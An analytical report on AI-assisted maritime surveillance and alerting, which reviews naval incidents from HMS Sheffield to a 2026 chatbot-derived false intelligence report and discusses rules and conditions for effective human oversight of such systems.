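A ship that switches off AIS disappears from much of the data that a system like Nordic Warden uses. Sea-Scan, which researchers at Trinity College Dublin are developing with the Irish Naval Service, is meant to find such ships by using undersea cables as sensors. Project lead Marco Ruffini compared it to having a microphone every ten metres. Such systems generally send pulses of light along an optical fibre and measure the small part that scatters back. Sound in the water strains the fibre slightly, which changes the returning light. An AI program then estimates the vessel's size, speed and direction.

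In October 2025 the patrol ship LÉ William Butler Yeats acted as the suspicious vessel. It switched off its AIS between Dublin and Holyhead and sailed slowly back and forth over CeltixConnect-1, a data cable between Ireland and Britain. The Irish Times reports that Sea-Scan detected the ship every time it crossed. The crew also tried to hide a smaller boat behind the ship, but the system distinguished the two. It also detected the ship dropping anchor near the cable.

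These detection results are encouraging, and the hidden boat was a harder test than a simple crossing. But the newspaper does not give the number of passes, and a perfect score on a few could be luck. Showing with 95% confidence that the true detection rate is above 90% would take 29 successful passes in a row. Even then, all the passes would involve the same ship, so they would reveal little about quieter vessels or rougher weather.

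The passes don't show how often the system raises false alarms, because a broken system that reported a ship every minute would also have "detected" the Yeats each time. To measure false alarms, the researchers need to record for long periods when they know from radar or cameras which vessels are nearby. Even an eight-hour trial with no false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of up to about nine a day.

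Correct detections can also burden the operator, because most ships that cross a cable are of no concern. If 50 such ships cross in a day and the system sends an alert for each one, the operator has 50 alerts to dismiss. Matching the detections to AIS could remove the ships that are broadcasting normally, but many of the remaining vessels might be small boats that are not required to carry AIS.

The reported range of up to two kilometres also limits what anyone can do with an alert. A ship making 12 knots covers that distance in a little over five minutes, which is rarely enough time for a patrol vessel to arrive before the ship reaches the cable, though staff could try to radio the ship. The system would be more useful against a ship that lingers, or for working out afterwards which ship was there when a cable broke.

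Sea-Scan is still at an early stage. Ireland's Department of Defence recently funded it. The country has a use for a sensor that doesn't need a ship nearby, because a shortage of sailors means the Naval Service can send only two of its eight ships to sea at a time.

### What operators say

Users' comments on these systems vary with their jobs, and those aboard ship talk mainly about speed. Leading Seaman Sean Brooks, who tried the British software in HMS Lancaster's operations room, said he could identify missile threats "more quickly than usual" and "even outwit the operations room". Lieutenant Commander Adam Leveridge, the ship's weapon engineer officer, called the performance of both programs against a live missile truly impressive.

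The comments are first-hand, and Brooks did the job the software is supposed to help with. But the Royal Navy chose which sailors to quote in an article about its new technology, and neither man described a false alarm or a recommendation he rejected. A faster identification is useful only if it is correct, so Brooks's comment would be stronger evidence if there were a record of when he and the rest of the room disagreed and who was right.

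Ashore, the main concern is the volume of work. Irish naval officer Commander Brian Matthews told a parliamentary committee that AI supplements the analysts who monitor shadow-fleet ships, because "we would never have enough analysts to do that level of work". The shortage is a sound reason to use software for sorting, but it also leaves few people to check what the software leaves out, so a sorting mistake may last a long time.

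Thomas ended his Nordic Warden slides by asking, "If we can't achieve Measurement of Effect, are we succeeding?" The published figures are not enough to answer this. A year without damage to a cable could mean that the warnings deterred an attacker, or that nobody tried. More tippers could mean better surveillance or a lower threshold for sending them. The headquarters could learn more by recording what the partner country did with each tipper and later judging whether it had been worth sending.

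The officers in the Intelligent Ship evaluation gave the most varied reports. Their frustration ranged from low to very high depending on the program, and Cooke and Tate attribute much of the variation to unfinished software and inconsistent screen designs. The same officers could feel less rushed but know less about the situation. If asked only whether the software helped, they would probably have mentioned feeling less rushed, because people notice extra time more easily than they notice what they have missed.

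Those officers also worked in half-hour episodes in a laboratory, not on night watches several weeks into a deployment. Neither the account of that evaluation nor the Royal Navy's account of the 2021 trial reports how rested the operators were or how their responses changed over a long watch. A fair trial would include ordinary night watches when the crew has no reason to expect a missile, and would record how many alerts each sailor opened, how long each check took and which alerts nobody opened.

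## What inquiries into real incidents found

When a warship is lost or shoots at the wrong aircraft, its navy usually reconstructs what each person in the operations room saw, heard and did. These inquiries cover conditions that trials leave out. The crews had often been at sea for weeks, expected a different kind of attack or none, and had minutes to decide whether to believe a warning.

The crews of HMS Sheffield and USS Stark had true warnings but did not act on them in time. The crew of USS Vincennes fired at an airliner, and the crew of USS Gettysburg fired at American jets, because they had misidentified the aircraft. In 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a false intelligence report, but called off the operation shortly before it began. Only the 2026 incident is known to have involved AI. The crews in the other four used older radars, radio receivers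 and combat systems, but they faced much the same decision as an operator with an AI alert.

### HMS Sheffield, 1982

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine jets attacked the British destroyer HMS Sheffield with Exocets, missiles that fly just above the waves. The attack killed 20 crew and injured 26, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament. Sheffield was one of three destroyers in an air-defence screen about 18 miles west of the main British force. According to Ash's *HMS Sheffield Tragedy*, an Argentine patrol aircraft had found the ship just after 07:50 and kept tracking it. A missile hit the ship at about 11:00 local time.

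Later accounts differ on how much warning Sheffield had. A defence minister's answer in Hansard (2000) gives the clearest official timings, and an earlier answer in Hansard (1986) explains why the ship's own equipment gave no warning.

| Time before impact | What the sensors showed | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 13 minutes | The carrier HMS Invincible detected a contact about 180 miles away | Officers judged it spurious, like many radar contacts in the previous few days |
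| About 6 minutes | The destroyer HMS Glasgow picked up the attacking aircraft's radar | Glasgow warned the rest of the force |
| About 5 minutes | Sheffield's own radio-emission receivers showed nothing, because its satellite link was interfering with them | Sheffield had Glasgow's warning, but some in the force doubted the contacts |

The five-minute figure is the better guide to how much time the crew had, because the 13-minute contact may not have been the attackers. If Invincible was with the main force, a contact 180 miles from it was at least 160 miles from Sheffield. To cover that distance in 13 minutes, the attackers would have had to average about 740 miles an hour, close to the speed of sound, and more if the minister meant nautical miles. That is implausibly fast for this aircraft and missile, so either the figures are imprecise or Invincible had detected something else. The minister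 said only that the contact would have been consistent with the Argentine aircraft.

Glasgow's warning was much stronger evidence, and the minister called it the first certain indication of an attack. It probably seemed less certain aboard Sheffield. The ship's air-defence officer, Nick Batho, published an account in 2006, which STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War* retells. He recalled many false reports of "Condor", the code name for the attacking jets' radar, over the preceding days. Each signal turned out to come from a British Sea Harrier, and the crew became sceptical of Condor reports.

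Sheffield's crew therefore had a reason to doubt the real warning, separate from Invincible's spurious radar contacts, because earlier warnings of the same type had repeatedly proved false. This is an example of the cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory. However, Batho was writing 24 years later about events for which others had blamed him, and the retelling may not preserve his exact words.

The crew's beliefs about the enemy made the doubt worse. Batho said secret intelligence reports had told him that Argentina had air-launched Exocets but had not fitted them to its Super Étendard jets. He expected attacks with ordinary bombs, for which a pilot has to see the ship, so he thought low cloud would protect Sheffield. During his watch, he went to the bridge to check the cloud because an inexperienced officer there had given him a surprising report. He then stopped at his cabin to look up Argentine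 bomb sights and spoke to some of the crew near the wardroom. He was still there when the loudspeakers called him back.

On his return, Batho asked whether a British fighter patrol was on the bearing of the reported radar, and was told there was not. It was a good question because every earlier report had turned out to be a Sea Harrier. Suppose, for illustration, that one Condor report in 20 is real and that nine out of ten false reports come from a patrol the ship knows about. Finding no patrol on that bearing rules out those false reports, which changes the odds that the report is real from 1 to 19 to 1 to 1.9, a probability of about 34%. The check takes seconds, but Batho could not ask until he had walked back from the wardroom.

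He did not fire chaff, the clouds of metal strips that can draw a missile away from a ship. Sheffield had 48 chaff rockets and each defensive pattern used 16, so three false alarms would have emptied the stock. He also still expected bombs. His concern about the rockets was reasonable for a doubtful warning, but other responses used up almost nothing. The crew could switch off the satellite link, call the air-defence officer back and prepare the weapons every time somebody reported Condor. A single threshold for acting on the warning would be too high for these steps or too low for firing chaff.

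The satellite link also deprived Sheffield of a second source by interfering with its receivers. While the link was on, the lack of a signal on them was no evidence that Glasgow was wrong. Batho said he had accepted the interference as a calculated risk and expected a colleague to silence the link as soon as a Condor report arrived. He believed the colleague did so, because the receivers identified the Exocet's homing radar, but only after the missile had hit.

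The Board of Inquiry thought that quick and correct reactions might have frustrated the attack. UK Defence Journal reports that the Board criticised the captain, a submariner, and his deputy, a helicopter pilot, because both lacked experience of air defence and neither was in the operations room. The Board also noted that the air-defence officer, Batho, was absent. He accepted that leaving was a serious error of judgement but said nobody could be certain that staying would have saved the ship. In September 1982 the fleet's commander-in-chief decided against disciplinary action.

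For decades, outsiders could not check these conclusions against the evidence. The defence ministry published the findings in 2006 with redactions and withheld the witness statements, as MercoPress' *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public* (2006) reports. The commander's own conclusions on the Board's report were declassified in September 2017, 35 years after the attack, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands*.

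### USS Stark, 1987

An Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, killing 37 sailors. The crew knew about the jet well before it fired, because an American surveillance aircraft had reported it and the frigate's radar was tracking it. But Iraqi jets often flew that way to attack tankers and had left American warships alone, so the crew treated this flight as routine. They radioed the pilot only shortly before the first missile struck, when their Phalanx anti-missile gun was still in standby.

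The U.S. Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, blamed the captain and his watch officers for failing to recognise the threat and to prepare the ship's defences. Both the captain and the tactical action officer left the service.

Here the crew's complacency came from correct reports about real aircraft that had done the ship no harm, so a more accurate radar would not have helped. An anomaly detector might not have helped either, because software trained on the previous months' traffic could have scored the flight as normal until the jet turned towards the frigate. A threat score based on heading and closest approach would have been more useful, but only if similar turns had not already caused many false alarms.

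### USS Vincennes, 1988

The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which connects its radar, displays and missiles, recorded its data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the U.S. Navy, could therefore compare what the equipment had measured with what the crew had reported.

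The recording showed the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at about 13,500 feet, but in the last minutes crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. The recording also showed the airliner sending a civilian identification code, but an operator reported a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The investigators thought his equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left it set to the airport's range after the airliner had flown on.

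The false descent is harder to explain. Fogarty's team attributed it to stress, fixation on the expected attack and unconscious distortion of the data. Later analysts have pointed to the track numbers. The system replaced the number Vincennes first gave the airliner when it matched the track to one from a nearby ship. The old number then went to a distant aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

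If that happened, a second person who checked with the same wrong number would have confirmed the mistake. Both explanations could be true, because a person who expects an attack is less likely to question a reading that fits that expectation.

The display made it harder to check whether the aircraft was climbing. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it as a number on a small display and compare successive readings. An airliner climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gains 250 feet in ten seconds, so two careful readings would have been enough. Fogarty recommended changing the display.

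The crew did check other sources. One sailor looked for the aircraft in a list of commercial flights but found no match. Someone called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged this. The ship also sent repeated radio warnings, but several went out on a military frequency that airliners don't normally monitor, and those on the civilian emergency frequency may not have made clear which aircraft they were for.

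Silence after such a call is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If nearly every attacker ignores the call and half of all harmless airliners also fail to answer, silence only doubles the odds that the aircraft is hostile. Odds of 1 to 999 would become 2 to 999. The fight with the gunboats gave the captain good reason to start from much higher odds, but it did not make silence more useful for telling an airliner from a fighter.

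The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, partly because its radar was silent and F-14s were not known to have much ability to attack ships. Vincennes' captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat, and he was directing a gun battle during that time.

Fogarty's team concluded that the captain had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. They also blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle. The version of the investigation that the Pentagon released in 1988 omitted the fact that Vincennes was in Iranian waters when it fired. Admiral William Crowe, America's most senior officer at the time, acknowledged the ship's location in 1992. The investigation's comparison of the recording with the crew's reports is still valuable, but its judgement of the captain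 deserves more scepticism because the navy was judging its own officer.

Aegis was highly automated for its time, but the crew made the judgment that the airliner was a fighter. The system's height and identification data were correct. A better detector would have changed little unless the correct data had also reached the captain in a form he could take in during a fight.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

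On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea. The jet was from USS Harry S. Truman, the carrier the cruiser was protecting. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at another Super Hornet, which escaped. The Houthi movement had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles launched from Yemen, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles.

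The U.S. Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He had lost track of the situation, and the team in his combat information center did not help him regain his understanding of it. The investigators also blamed poor cohesion within the carrier's group and too little training between the cruiser and the other units.

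A jet returning to a carrier and an incoming missile are both fast and heading towards the group, two of the features that matter to a threat score. But the share of such contacts that are hostile is very different when jets are returning than on an ordinary watch. If 20 jets return on a night when two missiles arrive, a fast inbound contact is ten times as likely to be friendly as hostile before the crew considers anything else. On such a night the crew most needs to know where its own aircraft are, and a more sensitive missile alarm would be little help.

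The investigation also criticised a lack of "forceful backup", the navy's term for subordinates speaking up firmly when a senior officer is making a mistake. A sailor who doubts an identification has to interrupt a captain who believes a missile is seconds away, and if the sailor is wrong, the delay could sink the ship, so it is unsurprising that people stay quiet. Adding a person to the process is a safeguard only if that person can realistically object in time.

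### The Chinese cargo ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim about the cargo came from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

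The known sequence, from CNN's account and other outlets' summaries of it, is this:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The answer drew on public information and secret signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out.
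4. Commanders treated the report as reliable and began preparing to intercept the ship.
5. Military aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board.
6. Officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's part in it and halted the operation.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the ship continued its voyage. CNN could not find out what it was really carrying.

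The chatbot is a language model, and it assessed what was in the ship rather than how the ship was moving. The ship may have followed an ordinary route, so adjusting the alert threshold of an anomaly detector would not have prevented this error. The case still belongs with the others because the report, like an alert from a shore centre, gave commanders a reason to send armed people to a particular ship.

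Accounts differ on how the secret material got into the chatbot's answer. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst fed the chatbot both classified and public information. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot itself combined public information with signals intelligence in government holdings. The difference affects how easily the analyst could have caught the mistake. An analyst who supplied the documents could have reread them, but if the chatbot found them itself, the analyst may never have seen the passage it misread, or known whether such a passage existed.

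#### How the standard format hid the chatbot's role

A standard report looks as if an analyst has already checked it, while an answer in a chat window looks like something a person should still check. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), published by the shipping news site gCaptain, suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Ynetnews adds that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable.

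This can mislead even a careful reader. If the operator in the earlier example passed on unchecked alerts in the form normally used for checked ones, a reader would assume about 26% were correct when only 1.9% were. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for chatbots and cargo manifests, but the mistake would be the same whatever they were.

The analyst's second use of AI changed the wording and layout without adding evidence. It may have removed signs of doubt, such as a vague source or an odd phrase, that would have prompted a reader to ask questions. With rules for marking intelligence that comes from AI, readers could have seen where the claim originated.

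In the tanker example from the British-led headquarters that ran Nordic Warden, the operator checked the low-speed alert against other information before writing to partner countries. By contrast, the published accounts of the Chinese case describe no independent check between the chatbot's answer and the report.

#### What stopped the boarding

Someone rechecked the evidence behind the report only shortly before the boarding, and it is unclear what prompted the check. A required review before any boarding would probably catch the next such error too, but one officer's private doubt might not. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that it is not known which verification procedures came before the preparations, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong.

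Officials had time to look again because a cargo ship moves slowly and the boarding needed aircraft, people and a plan. The captain of Vincennes did not have that time. But the preparations also created pressure to go ahead, because stopping becomes harder once aircraft are in the air and commanders expect a result.

The story's reliability is uncertain. CNN relied on four unnamed people, and according to Schuler only two of them described armed personnel preparing to board. Neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon responded to CNN. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, reports that US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, also did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The many published accounts contain no official confirmation or denial. They all repeat CNN's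 reporting, so their agreement is not independent support.

One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". China could have reacted strongly to an armed boarding, but no one can know whether the two countries would have fought. The narrower claim, that people were preparing an operation based on a chatbot's unsupported answer, is serious whether or not a war would have followed.

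### Time and second sources

The table compares the five incidents.

| Incident | Error | Time to decide | Second source | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield | Did not act on a true warning in time | About 5 minutes | Batho asked about friendly patrols, but late; the ship's own receivers were blocked | None |
| Stark | Treated a real attacker as routine | Minutes | The crew radioed the pilot shortly before impact | None |
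| Vincennes | Mistook an airliner for a fighter | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The crew tried several, but misread them or got no answer | None |
| Gettysburg | Mistook friendly jets for missiles | Minutes at most | Investigators found that the captain had information that should have stopped him | None reported |
| Chinese cargo ship | Believed a false claim about cargo | Long enough to prepare a boarding | Officials examined the underlying intelligence in time | A chatbot made the claim, and AI formatted it |

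Sheffield's crew did too little even though they had more warning than Vincennes' captain had to make his decision, and Vincennes' crew did too much, so time alone does not explain the outcomes. Five minutes was enough to silence a satellite link, find out where the Sea Harriers were and bring an officer down from the wardroom, but probably not if the crew did these things one after another and started only once they had stopped doubting the warning. A crew can save that time by agreeing in advance which easy steps to take after every warning, including warnings that nobody believes.

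Vincennes' crew also checked the identification equipment, the flight list and the radio, and still misidentified Flight 655. A second source is useful when it gives different answers for an attacker and a harmless contact, and when the error behind the first warning cannot affect it too. The position of friendly patrols met both conditions for Sheffield, as did the altitude of Flight 655 if the operator had the right track. The lack of a reply to radio calls on a frequency that the pilots weren't monitoring met neither condition well.

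Lessons from one kind of error may also make the other more likely. Vincennes shot down the airliner less than 14 months after the attack on Stark, and in the meantime the U.S. Navy had stressed to captains that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Under the threshold rule, the attack on Stark made missing a real attack seem worse, which lowers the amount of evidence a captain needs before firing. This was a sensible response to the 37 deaths on Stark, but it also made a mistake like the one on Vincennes more likely. Two incidents are too few to show how much it contributed.

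The same could happen with software. After an attack that its system missed, a navy would be under pressure to lower the alert threshold.

### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries follow disasters or near misses, so they provide almost no evidence of how often crews handle warnings well. Thirty ships that each received five alerts per four-hour watch would together receive about 330,000 a year. If one of those alerts led to an inquiry, the report might describe that alert in hundreds of pages without covering the others.

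It is hard to establish causes from inquiries into failures alone. Suppose inquiries found that crews had skipped an independent check in 80% of failures. If crews also skip the check for 80% of the alerts that end well, the inquiries have found no link between skipping it and failing. Someone would need to sample ordinary watches to learn how often crews skip the check when nothing goes wrong.

Hindsight also makes each doubt about the warning look like a mistake, because investigators know that a missile was coming. Aboard Sheffield, doubting Condor reports had been correct every time before 4 May. If there had been 19 false reports and then a true one, a crew that dismissed them all would have been right 95% of the time and still lost the ship. A fairer question would be whether the crew's routine response to a doubtful report made sense given what they knew, including how little effort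 simple precautions would have taken.

Even less is known about how often errors like the 2026 one occur. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, but not how many. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months, producing tens of millions of prompts. It is not known whether the analyst used that service. Even if every serious error on it became public, dividing errors by prompts would not give a useful error rate, because most prompts have nothing to do with identifying ships. A useful rate would require the number of AI-assisted reports that identified a target, and how many of those turned out to be wrong when someone checked the original evidence.

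## What human oversight requires and how it can be made effective

Somebody had the authority to decide in all five incidents, and four still ended badly. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check and reject a system's output, and to answer for acting on it. That takes more than appointing someone to approve alerts. Military rules reflect this in general terms but mostly leave navies to work out how much information and time a person needs.

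### What the rules ask

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The operator's display must clearly show the system's status, which actions the system will take and which the operator must take, and how to switch functions on and off. The armed services must also test each system in realistic conditions, certify that they have trained its operators, and watch for changes that call for new tests.

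The directive covers an alert only if the software that produces it is part of a weapon system. Its "semi-autonomous" category includes weapon systems that identify possible targets and cue them to an operator, as long as the operator chooses what to engage. The directive therefore appears to cover an alerting program built into a destroyer's combat system. It probably does not cover a program that alerts a shore centre to a slow tanker, even if the centre then sends a warship, or a chatbot that describes a ship's cargo.

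The directive sets no maximum false-alarm rate and no minimum time for a decision, though it assigns a senior official to set minimum standards of reliability. It also does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that defended this vagueness on the grounds that the right level of judgement changes with the setting. That is a fair point, but the vagueness also makes the rule hard to break.

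Two other policies apply to AI in general, including software that only raises alerts. Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires defence organisations to assess the ethical risks of their AI and to name senior officers responsible for it. NATO's principles of responsible use date from 2021, and the allies kept them when they revised their AI strategy in 2024. The principles call for lawful use, clear human responsibility, outputs that people can understand and trace, reliability within defined uses, the ability to disengage a system that does not behave as intended, and steps to limit bias.

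| Rule | Does it cover software that only raises alerts? | Main weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (US) | Yes, if the alerts are part of a weapon system | Leaves out most shore-based watch software |
| JSP 936 (UK) | Yes, if the software counts as AI | Sets a process, with no limit on alerts or errors |
| NATO principles | Yes, if the software counts as AI | Very general, and each country applies them itself |

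The condition in the second column matters because the Nordic Warden example began with a fixed speed limit near a cable, an expert rule that might not count as AI. An operator with 200 false alerts has the same problem whether a neural network or a simple rule produced them.

The American directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. Just Security reported that it was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since. The 2023 text is therefore the safest guide to what the directive requires.

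A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require autonomous weapons and military AI to allow supervision and intervention, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. That could cover some software that only advises. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

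Written rules also depend on people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. The office that teaches the guidelines had also filled only three of its ten posts by February.

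Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not bind the CIA, and wants the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. Those reviews would not help much with alerts, because semi-autonomous systems do not need the extra senior approval. Neither do supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment.

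### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for a person to be in control of a machine.

The first condition is tracking, which means that a system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a captain has good reason to hold fire on airliners. A threat score that stays the same whether or not an aircraft is on a civil air route does not track that reason. The condition applies to the crew and the equipment together. Aboard Vincennes, Aegis had measured the airliner's climb correctly, but the crew and equipment together did not respond to it.

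The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, among those who design or operate it, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects. Suppose a contractor chose the alert threshold, and neither the operator nor the captain knows that 98% of the alerts are false. The captain is still answerable under naval regulations, but the tracing condition fails because nobody in the chain has both the understanding and the responsibility.

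On this account, having a person approve each action is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. An operator who approves everything the system proposes has very little control. A captain who knows what Phalanx will engage, and who makes sure that no friendly aircraft will come within range before switching it to automatic, could meet both conditions without approving any shots.

The conditions are hard to turn into a specification. They do not settle whose reasons count when a captain's duty to protect the crew conflicts with the safety of people in an unidentified aircraft. They can also be met to different degrees, so a navy cannot use them to determine how many alerts one operator should handle. They are most useful for finding gaps, such as a threshold that nobody aboard can explain.

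### What a crew can check in the time available

With heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first see a low missile is roughly

radar horizon = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

The radar horizon for an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres is 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds.

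The crew has only part of the 92 seconds to decide. Suppose the radar and software need 15 seconds to form a track and raise an alert, and launching an interceptor takes another 10. If the interceptor averages 900 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, the crew has about 45 seconds to decide. If the crew wants time for a second shot, including 5 seconds to see whether the first one missed, it has about 31. All these figures are illustrative. Against the faster missile in the earlier example, which arrives 44 seconds after it appears, the same assumptions leave about 6 seconds to decide on a single shot.

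If an alert comes when a ship is 30 nautical miles from an undersea cable and moving towards it at 8 knots, the ship will reach the cable in 3.75 hours. A patrol vessel 50 nautical miles from the cable needs 2.5 hours to get there at 20 knots, so the shore centre has to send it within 75 minutes of the alert. The centre can keep checking the ship while the patrol vessel is on its way, and call the vessel back if the ship turns out to be harmless.

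| Check | Rough time needed | Missile, 31 to 45 seconds | Ship near a cable, 75 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the contact with a display of friendly aircraft or known ships | 5 seconds | Yes | Yes |
| Have a second operator look at the raw sensor data | 15 seconds | Yes, if done at the same time as other checks | Yes |
| Read why the software raised the alert | 20 seconds | Only if the crew skips something else | Yes |
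| Call by radio and wait for an answer | 3 minutes | No | Yes, several times |
| Look up the owner, last port and any sanctions | 10 minutes | No | Yes |
| Get a new satellite image | Hours | No | Only after the patrol vessel has left, if at all |

When the threat is a missile, the crew has to make most of its judgements before the alert. The captain decides in advance which weapons may fire automatically, in which directions, and what will cancel that permission. This can be real oversight if the captain changes the settings when the situation changes, for example when a carrier's jets are about to return. When the alert is about a ship near an undersea cable, a centre that approves it within a minute does so by choice or because too many other alerts are waiting.

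### Three views of faster decisions

People who want faster decisions point first to the amount of data. In *Accelerate Human-Machine Teaming in the Maritime Operations Center*, Posey, an American naval officer, argues that watchstanders at the headquarters that direct fleets need software to deal with information from the seabed to space, and that it should support their judgement without replacing it. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, goes much further. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it foresees AI that starts actions while humans monitor it. The reasons given are the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI.

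The arithmetic supports part of this case. If software raised the missile alert in 5 seconds instead of 15, the crew would have 41 seconds instead of 31, nearly a third more time to check. Slow decisions can also kill, as they did on HMS Sheffield. But a navy could just as easily use the extra ten seconds to fire sooner. The argument for speed also does not apply to a shore centre with 75 minutes, where the main problem is volume. Posey admits that bias and misunderstood context remain serious weaknesses, and he wants better training to address them. His article is a short appeal to the head of the navy and contains no measurements.

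Other officers accept AI as an aid as long as it does not weaken command authority. Babick wrote *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* for executive officers, who are second in command of a ship. He wants software that runs aboard without a network, shows its sources and its uncertainty, and makes its failures obvious to the crew. He argues that a captain who accepts a machine's recommendation is entirely responsible for the outcome. The White House memorandum also places responsibility for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz.

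This position fits how ships already work. A captain who will answer for a mistake has a strong reason to ask where an alert came from, and shared responsibility can leave everyone thinking that somebody else has checked. Babick, a retired naval officer, now works for EdgeRunner and has a background in AI that runs locally, so his demand for software that needs no network also suits his line of business. It is still sensible for a ship that may lose its satellite link. The position is weaker in another respect, because holding a captain responsible does not give the captain evidence. The captain of Vincennes was fully responsible for his ship but could not see the airliner's altitude on the large screens in front of him.

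Critics hold that human approval can be a formality. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has argued that AI should support human judgement in armed conflict, not replace it, and that people need enough time and information to make the judgements the law requires. An operator who is tired, busy or afraid to overrule the machine may satisfy a rule requiring human approval without improving the decision. In the earlier calculation, the predictive value stays at 1.9% if the operator approves every alert.

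### Patriot and Aegis

The critics' best-known evidence comes from air defence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's Aegis. Both are highly automated and can detect, track and engage aircraft and missiles. The study describes the Army's practice as leaning towards trust in the system and the Navy's as leaning towards trust in the human.

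During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising general threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. A human decided to fire, so the battery met the usual definition of having a human in the loop.

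The captain of an Aegis ship approves in advance the rules under which the system may act, and can choose among levels of automation from manual operation to automatic firing. Crews train to adjust these settings to the situation. This comes close to meeting the need shown by the missile calculation, because people make their judgements earlier, when they have enough time.

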